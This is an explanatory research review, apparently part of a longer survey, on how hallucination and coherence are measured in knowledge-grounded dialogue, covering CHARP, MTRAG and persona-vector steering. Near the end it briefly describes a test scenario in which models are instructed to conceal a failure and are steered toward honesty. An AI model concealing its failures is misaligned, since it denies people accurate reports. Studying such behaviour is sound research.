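CHARP supplies such questions. Ghaddar and colleagues edited 1,080 examples from FaithDial so that each passage contains two facts, one relevant to the user's question and one distracting. Each example has an easy and a hard version, with the same passage and correct reply. The last message in the easy version includes everything needed to identify the relevant fact, while the hard version also requires information from an earlier message.

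In one example, the user mentions early on that their sister bakes for Ladurée in France. Several messages later, the user wonders whether she could work in a different country with good opportunities for bakers. According to the passage, France has 34,000 bakeries, while Germany, where bread is a significant part of the cuisine, has about 10,000. The correct reply suggests Germany, even though France has more bakeries, because the sister already works in France.

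In the easy version, the user asks for a country "other than France". FLAN-base, the version of T5 that had scored 0.3%, replied with only the fact about Germany. In the hard version, it gave the number of bakeries in both countries and made no suggestion, although everything in both replies came from the passage.

Other examples need a little reasoning. A user who has said her favourite colour is red might ask which fruit has the same colour. The accompanying passage covers both red and green fruit.

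The critic's verdicts on the hard set look very different from people's:

| Replies | Flagged as hallucinated by the critic | Judged correct by people |
|---|---|---|
| GODEL-base | 0.6% | 13% |
| FLAN-base | 1.9% | 10% |
| Human-written correct replies | 16.0% | Correct by design |

The critic flagged the correct replies about 27 times as often as GODEL-base's replies, most of which were wrong. Ranking by hallucination rate would therefore place GODEL-base's replies above the correct ones.

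Most of the models' failures must have a cause other than the need to use the history, however. On the easy set, where the models didn't need the earlier messages, people still judged only 21% of GODEL-base's replies and 23% of FLAN-base's to be correct. On the hard set, where they did, the figures were 8 points lower for GODEL-base and 13 for FLAN-base. The models seem to make little use even of the latest message, and training on FaithDial may have led them to repeat anything in a passage.

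### Why the critic has to get this wrong

If a second user's sister bakes in Germany and wants to leave, the same passage makes France the right suggestion for her. A reply that suggests Germany is then correct for the first user and wrong for the second. The critic must return the same verdict for both, because it receives the same passage K and the same reply r. Training cannot fix this, because the cases differ only in the conversation history H, which is not part of the critic's input.

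The critic also flags correct replies for a related reason. "She could try moving to Germany" refers to a sister and her wish to move, which appear only in the conversation, so a strict check against the passage finds the reply unsupported. Better replies usually draw more on the conversation, so they contain more that the critic can flag.

In one CHARP example, a user who likes the colour salmon is thinking of painting a new car in it. The passage contains a fact about salmon's elegance and another about Michelangelo painting the Sistine Chapel. GODEL-base replied, "Nice. Did you know Michelangelo took four years to paint the Sistine Chapel?" ChatGPT called salmon a great choice for the car, then also brought up Michelangelo. People accepted ChatGPT's reply, but the critic flagged it. Ghaddar and colleagues attribute this mainly to the passage not mentioning a new car.

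The experiments with shortened histories provide further evidence. When Ghaddar and colleagues trained GODEL-base without history and then tested it with the full conversation, the critic's score rose to 8.4%. They suspect the model treated the conversation as part of the passage and used it in its replies. Some of that material may have been accurate, but the critic cannot determine whether it was.

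Using both the passage and the conversation as sources, as VISTA partly does, would avoid many of these false alarms.

### What kinds of mistakes people found

Ghaddar and colleagues' annotators sorted each reply into one of seven categories. The study also included Llama-2-7B in two forms, one trained on FaithDial and one that received only instructions and three examples. Mixtral and ChatGPT worked from the same kind of prompt. These are the results on the hard set, in percent:

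| Verdict | GODEL-base | FLAN-base | Llama, trained | Llama, prompted | Mixtral, prompted | ChatGPT, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 13 | 10 | 27 | 13 | 64 | 56 |
| Answers, but adds information from outside the passage | 1 | 0 | 0 | 37 | 14 | 13 |
| Repeats the whole passage, including the distraction | 36 | 49 | 35 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| Professes ignorance, then repeats some or all of the passage | 12 | 14 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
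| Repeats only the distraction | 31 | 20 | 19 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Merges the two facts into something wrong | 7 | 7 | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Wrong for another reason, such as severe hallucination | 0 | 0 | 1 | 32 | 4 | 12 |
| *Flagged by the critic* | *0.6* | *1.9* | *3.7* | *54.0* | *16.3* | *22.8* |

For GODEL-base, 79% of the replies repeated the passage and were grounded but didn't properly answer the user. The 13% score depends on a strict standard, though. A more lenient annotator might accept some of the replies that give both facts, since they include the right one. If all of those replies counted as correct, GODEL-base would score 49%.

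The replies that profess ignorance probably come from FaithDial's rule for questions that the passage can't answer. FLAN-base gave such replies 3% of the time on the easy set and 14% on the hard set. It apparently treated the passage as unhelpful when it failed to connect the question to the earlier messages.

The critic's scores do track hallucination. Adding up the annotators' rows for outside information, merged facts and other errors gives rough hallucination rates of 8% for GODEL-base, 27% for Mixtral, 34% for ChatGPT and 78% for the prompted Llama. The critic's scores are lower but put the four models in the same order. Ghaddar and colleagues call the scores of Mixtral and ChatGPT misleadingly high because the critic penalises unusual wording. That may be true of particular replies, but their own annotators found hallucinations in even more replies than the critic did. Mixtral hallucinated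 more than GODEL-base but was also correct about five times as often, and the critic could detect only the difference in hallucination.

Ghaddar and colleagues also argue that FaithDial training damages a model's ability to use the conversation. The cleanest comparison is between Llama with and without this training, and the results are more mixed. Training raised the share of correct replies from 13% to 27%. It also nearly eliminated outside information and severe errors, but replaced them with recitations of the passage. That may be an improvement for a small model that invents a lot. Mixtral and ChatGPT did far better without the training, but they are much larger, and Ghaddar and colleagues didn't test them with it.

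### A judge with the conversation and the answer

Human annotation is slow, so Ghaddar and colleagues used GPT-4-turbo to sort the replies into the same seven categories. The prompt included the full conversation, the passage, the correct reply and two worked examples for each category. Agreement between GPT-4-turbo and human annotators was high, with a kappa of 0.84 to 0.92 depending on the model and the set. Agreement among human annotators ranged from 0.88 to 0.97 on a smaller sample.

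GPT-4-turbo was clearly a better judge than the critic, but it was also a far more capable model and, unlike the critic, was given the conversation and the correct reply. The experiment doesn't show how much each difference contributed. Real conversations don't come with a correct reply, so good agreement when the judge has one is weak evidence of how it would do on them. Its most common confusions also make it harder to use for measuring hallucination, because it sometimes put replies that merged facts, or that claimed not to know the answer and then recited facts, in the category that includes severe hallucinations.

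### Asking about coherence separately

Some researchers had already asked people two separate questions about each reply. Dziri, Madotto and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Path Hunter*, studied a version of GPT-2 that receives facts as short triples, such as a book, "written by" and an author. Annotators decided whether each of 1,500 replies hallucinated. They also judged whether it was coherent given the dialogue history, "even if it was identified as hallucinated". The researchers varied only how the system chose each next word:

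| How the system chose words | Hallucinated | Coherent |
|---|---|---|
| Always the likeliest word | 21% | 82% |
| The likeliest sequence among several candidates | 26% | 83% |
| At random from the likeliest words, up to a total probability of 0.9 | 32% | 84% |
| Same, up to a total probability of 0.5 | 33% | 88% |
| At random from the 20 likeliest words | 40% | 80% |

Hallucination nearly doubled from the top row to the bottom row, while coherence stayed between 80% and 88% with no clear trend, so neither score could be used to estimate the other. In the bottom row, the two percentages add up to about 121%, which means at least about 21% of those replies were both hallucinated and coherent.

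The same researchers built a repair step that replaces suspicious names with names from the supplied facts. It cut the hallucination rate from 97.5% to 56.5% on replies from the GPT-2 system that their own critic had flagged. Their human evaluation this time covered fluency, which fell from 92.5% to 88.5%, but not coherence. One repaired reply says of the footballer Wayne Rooney that "he is married to United Kingdom". *RHO (ρ)* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a later system that reduced hallucination further. Ji, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it occasionally gives an irrelevant reply because it focuses on avoiding hallucination. They don't say how often, since their human evaluation also covered fluency but not coherence.

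Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Cause-Effect Look at Alleviating Hallucination of Knowledge-grounded Dialogue Generation*, tried almost the opposite of what FaithDial training did to GODEL-base. Their method penalises words that the model would produce from the document regardless of the conversation. It runs the model twice, once with the full dialogue and once with only the latest message, and subtracts:

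score of a word = p(word | document, full dialogue) − λ × p(word | document, latest message)

The system picks the word with the highest score. The weight λ is 1 for the first word, 0.3 for the second, 0.09 for the third and so on, so the correction mainly affects the first few words of a reply.

They tested this on GLM, a Chinese model with 10 billion parameters. In annotated replies to fixed dialogues, the share with false information fell from 39% to 17%, while generic replies stayed at about 20%, so the model wasn't simply becoming evasive. People also chatted with both versions, and others rated the results:

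| Rating | Without the method | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence (0 to 2, higher is better) | 1.803 | 1.795 |
| Informativeness (0 to 2, higher is better) | 1.741 | 1.721 |
| Inconsistency with the dialogue (0 to 1, lower is better) | 0.137 | 0.095 |
| Hallucination (0 to 1, lower is better) | 0.226 | 0.191 |

Hallucination dropped much less in live chats than on fixed dialogues. It is still reasonable to consider the drop a real improvement, because coherence and informativeness barely changed. The hallucination score alone would not have been enough to conclude this.

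### MTRAG and newer models

All of these models are old, and most are tiny by current standards. Newer work mostly concerns retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and the model answers from them. *MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from IBM, contains 110 conversations about Wikipedia topics, finance, government and technical documentation. Annotators chatted with a working system and corrected its passages and answers as they went. Each of the 842 test questions comes with this corrected history, so the history is gold.

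MTRAG asks for four separate properties. An answer should be faithful to the passages or the earlier conversation, appropriate to the question, natural, and complete. Allowing the earlier conversation as a source removes the problem with the baker's sister, at least in principle. Three annotators rated each answer to 152 questions from 1 to 4:

| Answers by | Faithful | Appropriate | Natural | Complete |
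|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.8 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o | 3.5 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.7 |

These models answered the right question, but their answers were not faithful to the passages. In CHARP, by contrast, GODEL-base stayed faithful to its passage but failed to answer the question. Scoring only appropriateness would not have revealed the problem with these models.

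Katsis and colleagues also compared automatic scores with annotators' preferences between answers. A judge that scores only faithfulness tracked annotators' faithfulness ratings well, but its correlation with their overall preferences was 0.01. A judge that compares the answer with a human-written one had a correlation of 0.33, which is still weak.

They handle abstention with a simple rule. Before applying any metric, a judge model decides whether the answer amounts to "I don't know":

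| | The model gives at least part of an answer | The model says it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| The documents contain at least part of the answer | The metric's usual score | 0 |
| The documents don't contain the answer | 0 | 1 |

In the earlier example about dogs in the lighthouse, "I'm not sure about dogs" now scores 0. But "The lighthouse dates from 1874" counts as an answer, so it keeps its usual score, which is perfect on faithfulness. The rule only changes how abstentions are scored, so irrelevant answers still have to be detected with the other metrics.

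A 2026 competition based on MTRAG combines those metrics. As *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) explains, it ranks complete systems by the harmonic mean of several measures of quality and faithfulness. Elchafei, Emam and colleagues (2026), in *H-RAG at SemEval-2026 Task 8*, report 0.2488 for similarity to the reference answer, 0.2703 for faithfulness and 0.6508 from a judge of overall quality:

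3 / (1/0.2488 + 1/0.2703 + 1/0.6508) = 0.324

An ordinary average would be 0.390. The harmonic mean stays close to the lowest scores, which makes it hard to win by reciting documents. A system with perfect faithfulness and 0.1 on the other two measures would get a harmonic mean of 0.14, but an ordinary average of 0.4. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) reports that in a separate contest, where teams received the right passages, the winning entry scored 0.7827 and the best baseline 0.6390. The winning entry generated answers with seven models and used a judge to pick one for each question.

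Ignoring the conversation can also cause retrieval errors before the model writes anything. If a user asks who runs Apple and then types "its address?", a search for those two words alone won't find the right passages. The model could then be perfectly faithful to the wrong ones. *MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with 666 harder tasks, tested a fix in which a language model first rewrites the question so that it makes sense alone. For questions that depend on earlier messages, the share of all relevant passages that appeared in the top five results rose from 0.39 to 0.52.

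MTRAG-UN also has scores for newer models. These are the results when models receive the right passages, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Answers by | Faithfulness | Quality compared with a human-written answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Mistral Large 675B | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.54 |

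Llama 3.3 scores higher than Mistral Large on faithfulness but lower on quality, so the ranking still depends on which score is used. These are all open-weight models well behind the best systems of late 2026, which may no longer show such gaps.

The human-written answers score only 0.85 for faithfulness. When the judge compares the same answers with passages from an automatic search, the score drops to 0.69 because the passages are different. As with CHARP's 16%, a score below perfect partly reflects the information given to the judge.

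Rosenthal and colleagues found that GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3 handled unanswerable questions comparatively well, often by saying that they didn't know. No model managed this in the original MTRAG tests. All the models did badly on underspecified questions, because they tended to answer one plausible interpretation when they should have asked what the user meant. Such an answer can be entirely faithful to the passages, so Rosenthal and colleagues left these questions out of the usual metrics and used a separate judge that checks only whether the model asked for clarification.

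## Persona vectors: scoring hallucination and coherence separately

The models that recited their passages on CHARP learned to do so in training. Researchers can also push a trained model towards or away from hallucination while it writes, by changing its internal activations. The hallucination score can again be misleading, because a hard enough push can lower it just by making the model incoherent.

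*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) treats hallucination as a character trait of the model, like malice or sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them too readily). A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 on the trait and, separately, on coherence. Several groups reused the paper's questions and judges in 2026, and their work provides some evidence on whether the two scores measure different things.

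### Finding a direction and pushing along it

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every layer of the model produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. The method assumes that some pattern in these numbers grows stronger when the model makes things up.

To find the pattern, researchers put 20 questions to the model under five instructions that encourage hallucination and five that don't. Ten answers for each pairing give 20 × 5 × 10 = 1,000 answers on each side. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, describe the filter that comes next. An answer from the first group stays if its trait score is at least 50, and one from the second group stays if its trait score is below 50. Answers with a coherence below 50 drop out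 of both. The researchers average the activations over the tokens of the remaining answers and subtract:

v = average activations in hallucinating answers − average activations in the others

This v is the persona vector, and each layer has its own. Steering means adding some multiple of it while the model writes:

new activations = old activations + α × v

A positive α should produce more hallucination and a negative α less. In an invented example with only two activations, averages of (3, 1) and (1, 2) give v = (3, 1) − (1, 2) = (2, −1). Steering with α = −0.5 then changes activations of (2, 2) to (2, 2) − 0.5(2, −1) = (1, 2.5).

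Discarding incoherent answers makes sense when researchers compute the vector, since those answers would mix features of garbled text into it. It is a problem only when they measure a hallucination rate.

*Persona Vectors* uses a single direction for hallucination, which may also fit it less well than other traits because a model can invent a citation, a species or a date for different reasons. *Neural Transparency* (2025) tested whether projections onto such vectors followed the strength of a trait in the model's instructions, from level 1 to level 5. The level explained 73% to 90% of the variation for empathy, toxicity and three other traits, but 34% for hallucination.

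### What the judge counts

The hallucination judge checks for facts that the model made up to seem knowledgeable. Its prompt includes the question and the answer but no document or reference answer, so it can only check facts against what the judge model learned in training.

One question is about the mating habits of the Pacific Tree Octopus, which doesn't exist. In an example from Angell and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B replied on one attempt that it couldn't find any information, and scored zero for hallucination. On another attempt it supplied a Latin name and a habitat, and got the top score.

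The questions are designed to elicit hallucinations, so the scores don't estimate how often a model hallucinates in ordinary use. In *Persona Dosing*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to bring models to hallucination scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 by varying the strength of steering. They couldn't reach any of these scores with Gemma 3 4B, but stronger steering raised its score to about 95, so it must have started above 80.

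Abstentions are hard to score here too. The judge can reply that the model refused instead of giving a number. Under the scoring rule that Jin and colleagues use, an answer has no score if the judge puts less than a quarter of its probability on numbers. A flat refusal to discuss the octopus could therefore be left out of the average, while a politer "I couldn't find anything" counts as zero and lowers the average, even though both are good answers.

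### How far steering moves the score

Jin and colleagues measured how high steering could push the hallucination score while average coherence stayed at 75 or above. They compared the vectors just described with PersonaDose, a trained add-on that takes a written description of the trait and adjusts the activations to match. A high hallucination score counts as success here because the test measures control.

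| Highest hallucination score at coherence 75 or above | Added vector | PersonaDose |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 | 91.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 98.7 | 88.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.2 | 94.8 |

So adding a vector can make two of these models hallucinate on nearly every trap question while still writing intelligibly. Intermediate levels of hallucination were harder to hit. When Jin and colleagues tuned PersonaDose to a hallucination score of 80 on one set of questions, Llama scored 71 and Qwen 61 on new questions.

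Subtracting the vector is of more practical interest than adding it, but seems to work less reliably. *Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) describes a vector for altruism in Qwen2.5 7B. Adding it raised the model's average gift to another player from $15 to as much as $55 out of $100. Subtracting it had small and erratic effects, and strong subtraction even made some offers more generous. The paper notes that Chen, Arditi and colleagues also found steering towards a trait more effective than steering away from it.

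In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) instructed models to hallucinate, then subtracted the hallucination vector at different places in the network. Their measure averages the result over coherence levels from 80 upwards, and a higher score means better suppression. Steering three attention heads, small components that move information between tokens, scored 73.1 in Qwen2.5 7B and 91.2 in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering the output of the whole attention layer scored 37.3 and 55.8. Where the vector is subtracted clearly matters, but undoing an instruction to hallucinate may be easier than preventing hallucinations that arise without one.

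A more natural test is to steer an ordinary model towards the truth. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, did this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The score combines two judgments:

score = % truthful × % informative / 100

The score multiplies truthfulness by informativeness, so a model that always declined to answer would be 100% truthful and 0% informative, and would score 0. Gemma 2 9B scored 79.5 without steering, 84.8 when steered with a simple difference of averages, and 92.2 with a version that filters out unrelated features such as topic and style. Multiplying the two measures is a good way to penalize empty answers, but it doesn't show which one improved, since 90% × 90% and 100% × 81% both come to 81.

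### When the answers stop making sense

Steering too strongly damages the text. At high strengths, Sun and Zhang saw grandiose language, reasons that didn't match the model's decision, and switches between English and Chinese. Izawa and colleagues found that coherence fell whether they added or suppressed a trait, and that it fell faster when they added one. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, hardly reflected this loss. For every trait except hallucination, they changed by no more than 0.5%, even at strengths where the text had become incoherent.

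A garbled answer makes few recognisable claims, so a hallucination judge will tend to score it low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model hallucinates in 40 of 100 answers and gets the other 60 right. Steering then turns 40 of the answers into gibberish and leaves the rest exactly as they were. It has corrected nothing, but the measured rate depends on which answers it broke:

| Answers that steering broke | Hallucinated | Right | Gibberish | Rate over all answers | Rate after discarding gibberish |
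|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 30 hallucinated, 10 right | 10 | 50 | 40 | 10% | 17% |
| 16 hallucinated, 24 right | 24 | 36 | 40 | 24% | 40% |
| 5 hallucinated, 35 right | 35 | 25 | 40 | 35% | 58% |

The rate over all answers falls every time because gibberish counts as not hallucinating. Angell and colleagues use a rule of this kind, in which an answer is a hallucination only if its trait and coherence scores are both at least 50. That is reasonable for estimating how often a model produces a readable hallucination, but a lower rate would be misleading as evidence that steering had made the model more truthful.

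Discarding the gibberish gives the right result only in the third row, where steering broke the same share of both kinds. There is no reason to expect equal shares. If the model breaks down first on questions it knows little about, it would also have hallucinated on those questions, so the hallucination rate measured on the remaining answers will be too low.

The simplest protection is to publish all three counts, so that readers can work out the highest and lowest possible hallucination rates. In the second row, the rate is 50% if every discarded answer counts as a hallucination and 10% if none does, so we can't tell from the data whether it fell from 40%.

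### Comparing methods at the same coherence

A fairer comparison holds one score still while the other varies. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, adjust the steering strength of each method until average coherence is close to 80, then read off the trait score. They interpolate between the nearest settings on either side. If a method scored 60 for the trait at a coherence of 84 and 72 at a coherence of 78 (invented numbers), its score at 80 would be

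60 + (84 − 80) / (84 − 78) × (72 − 60) = 68

They averaged the results over malice, sycophancy and hallucination:

| Average trait score at coherence 80 | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona vector, one layer | 46.1 | 49.8 | 74.8 |
| Separate strength for each token, one layer | 91.1 | 98.8 | 83.3 |
| Separate strength for each token, all layers | 98.6 | 99.2 | 96.8 |

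The lower two rows show Heyman and Vandeputte's own method, which imitates the way a written instruction affects some tokens strongly and others hardly at all. It outperformed the others by a wide margin on the Llama models. The results depend on comparing methods at a coherence of 80. Heyman and Vandeputte also compared methods at the coherence the model had when it was only instructed to show the trait, and there the persona vector scored 34.8 on Qwen, less than half its score at 80.

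Averages can also hide how much scores vary between answers. A mean coherence of 80 might mean that every answer scored 80, or that four fifths scored 100 and the rest were nonsense that scored 0. Users would experience these cases very differently, and the second would bring back the problem of what to do with the nonsense.

A strength chosen and tested on the same questions may not preserve coherence on new ones. Jin and colleagues picked settings that kept coherence at 75 or above on ten questions for each trait, then tested those settings on ten new questions. On the new questions, PersonaDose stayed above the threshold for all three main traits in Gemma, two in Qwen and only one in Llama.

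They also checked the coherence scores with three other judges, which was worthwhile because GPT-4.1-mini had done all the main scoring. They aimed both methods at the same trait score and compared coherence. Across 17 combinations of trait and target score in Llama, all three judges rated PersonaDose's answers as more coherent than the vector method's, by 11.7 points with Gemini 3.5 Flash, 12.9 with Claude Sonnet 5 and 16.1 with GPT-5.6 Luna. These results make the coherence advantage fairly believable, but they cover six traits together, so they provide little evidence about hallucination in particular.

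### "No hallucinations" as part of coherence

All these comparisons need a coherence score that doesn't depend on hallucination, but some of the rubrics count hallucinations against coherence. The rubric that Heyman and Vandeputte print gives 100 to an answer that shows a clear understanding of the question and "contains no hallucinations or other signs of confusion". Sun and Zhang use the same wording. Izawa and colleagues likewise describe coherence as clarity and the absence of hallucinations and confusion.

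Angell and colleagues print a coherence rubric that includes "no signs of confusion or incoherence" but doesn't mention hallucinations. Oddly, Heyman and Vandeputte credit their wording to Chen, Arditi and colleagues, and so do Angell and colleagues. Jin and colleagues don't print their rubric, but explain that coherence measures intelligibility, not factual correctness.

The version with the extra phrase also contradicts itself, because it later includes an instruction not to consider correctness and a note that a completely incorrect answer could still score 100. A made-up Latin name for the octopus is both incorrect and a hallucination, so the judge can follow only one of the two instructions.

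If the judge follows the first, the error in the coherence score depends on the direction of steering. Steering a model towards hallucination lowers the score by definition, so an effective method appears to make answers less coherent than it does. Steering away from hallucination creates a worse problem for anyone hoping to reduce it, because the score can hide damage to the answers. Suppose the judge deducts 15 points for a hallucination, and steering removes the hallucination but garbles the answer enough to lose 15 points. The coherence score stays the same even though the answer is more garbled.

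In practice, the judge seems mostly to follow the second instruction. The results at coherence 80 allow a rough check, because Heyman and Vandeputte used the rubric with the extra phrase. Their best average for the three traits was 99.2. Even if malice and sycophancy both scored the maximum of 100, hallucination must have scored at least

3 × 99.2 − 100 − 100 = 97.6

Answers that were almost entirely hallucinated therefore still averaged about 80 for coherence. The phrase can't have lowered their average by more than about 20 points, and some of that drop was probably real damage from steering.

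In an example from Jin and colleagues, hallucination also rose sharply while coherence fell only slightly. Someone asks how the Quantium X7, an invented processor, differs from earlier ones. With light steering, Qwen3 8B answered that the processor wasn't real and scored 8.6 for hallucination and 88.0 for coherence. With stronger steering, it described the processor's advances as fact and scored 91.4 for hallucination and 84.1 for coherence. This is a single pair of answers, picked for readability.

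A few points can still matter when methods are close, and removing the phrase has no downside. Even without it, the rubric measures something narrower than coherence in a conversation, because the judge is given only one question and one answer. It would give full marks to a fluent chicken recipe even if the user had mentioned being vegetarian four messages earlier.

### Steering through several turns

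Nearly all of this evidence comes from single questions. Jin and colleagues say they didn't test long conversations, and Angell and colleagues leave them to future work. A few papers steer a model through a whole conversation, but they measure other traits.

*DIAL* (2026) describes a trained steering method and a test in which ten unrelated requests form one conversation, with every steered response left in the history. From the second turn to the tenth, the method scored 0.65 lower than on the same requests asked alone, on a scale from 0 to 2. A variant trained with one to four unrelated earlier turns scored between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout, while the original fell to 0.75 by turn ten. This suggests that much of the loss came from the presence of any earlier text, which the original was trained without, so the steered responses themselves may not be the main cause.

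Xenos and colleagues steered models for 20 turns and tracked the share of replies that were both fluent and on the chosen concept. Their method held this share at 80%, while other steering methods drifted. Requiring both properties in the same reply is stricter than averaging each one separately, and would work well for measuring hallucination.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) comes closest to testing hallucination. The researchers steer a model towards honesty for five turns, in 20 scenarios where its instructions are to conceal a failure. An unsteered copy of the model plays the user and asks about one aspect of the failure per turn. The researchers also count how many sentences closely resemble one from an earlier turn. This count rises in any conversation as the number of earlier sentences grows, so they report it for unsteered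 conversations too.

In these designs the steered model writes its own history, which makes the final score hard to interpret. If steering stops the model from giving the lighthouse's date as 1847 in the first turn, its later answers about the lighthouse's age may be right because the history is right, and steering during those later turns might have no effect. Similarly, if steering makes the model repeat itself, the repetition stays in the history and the model may copy it.

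Separating these effects takes four conditions with the same user messages. In this invented example, each cell is the hallucination score of the last answer:

| | Earlier answers from the unsteered model | Earlier answers from the steered model |
|---|---|---|
| Last answer without steering | 40 | 30 |
| Last answer with steering | 25 | 20 |

Comparing two complete conversations, one steered and one not, shows a drop from 40 to 20. In the other two cells, steering only the last answer gives a drop of 15 points, and a better history alone gives a drop of 10. These effects overlap, so they add up to 25 rather than 20. Each cell also needs a coherence score. As with the history replacement described earlier, a user's message may no longer fit after the histories are swapped.

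Researchers would also have to decide which tokens to steer. A model processes the whole conversation before each answer, and steering can apply to that earlier text or only to the new answer. Heyman and Vandeputte tried both and found little difference, but their earlier text was one short question. After ten turns, the earlier text could be thousands of tokens long and include an unsteered history that the researchers meant to leave alone. A steering strength chosen on single questions may also not suit such a conversation.

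Angell and colleagues propose a different use of a steered history. Their method samples answers from a model steered towards hallucination, then weights each one by how likely the unsteered model was to write it. This estimates how often the unsteered model hallucinates, with far fewer samples when hallucinations are rare. For a conversation, the weights multiply:

weight = (p1 / s1) × (p2 / s2) × ... × (pn / sn)

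Here p is the probability of an answer under the unsteered model and s is its probability under the steered one, each given the conversation so far. A simulated user writes the messages between answers. In principle, the weights convert steered conversations into an estimate for unsteered ones, so it shouldn't matter which model wrote the history. They haven't tried this, and multiplying the ratios p/s across answers is likely to cause problems. If the unsteered model is a tenth as likely as the steered one to write each of five answers, the conversation's weight is 0.00001, and the few conversations with large weights would determine the estimate.
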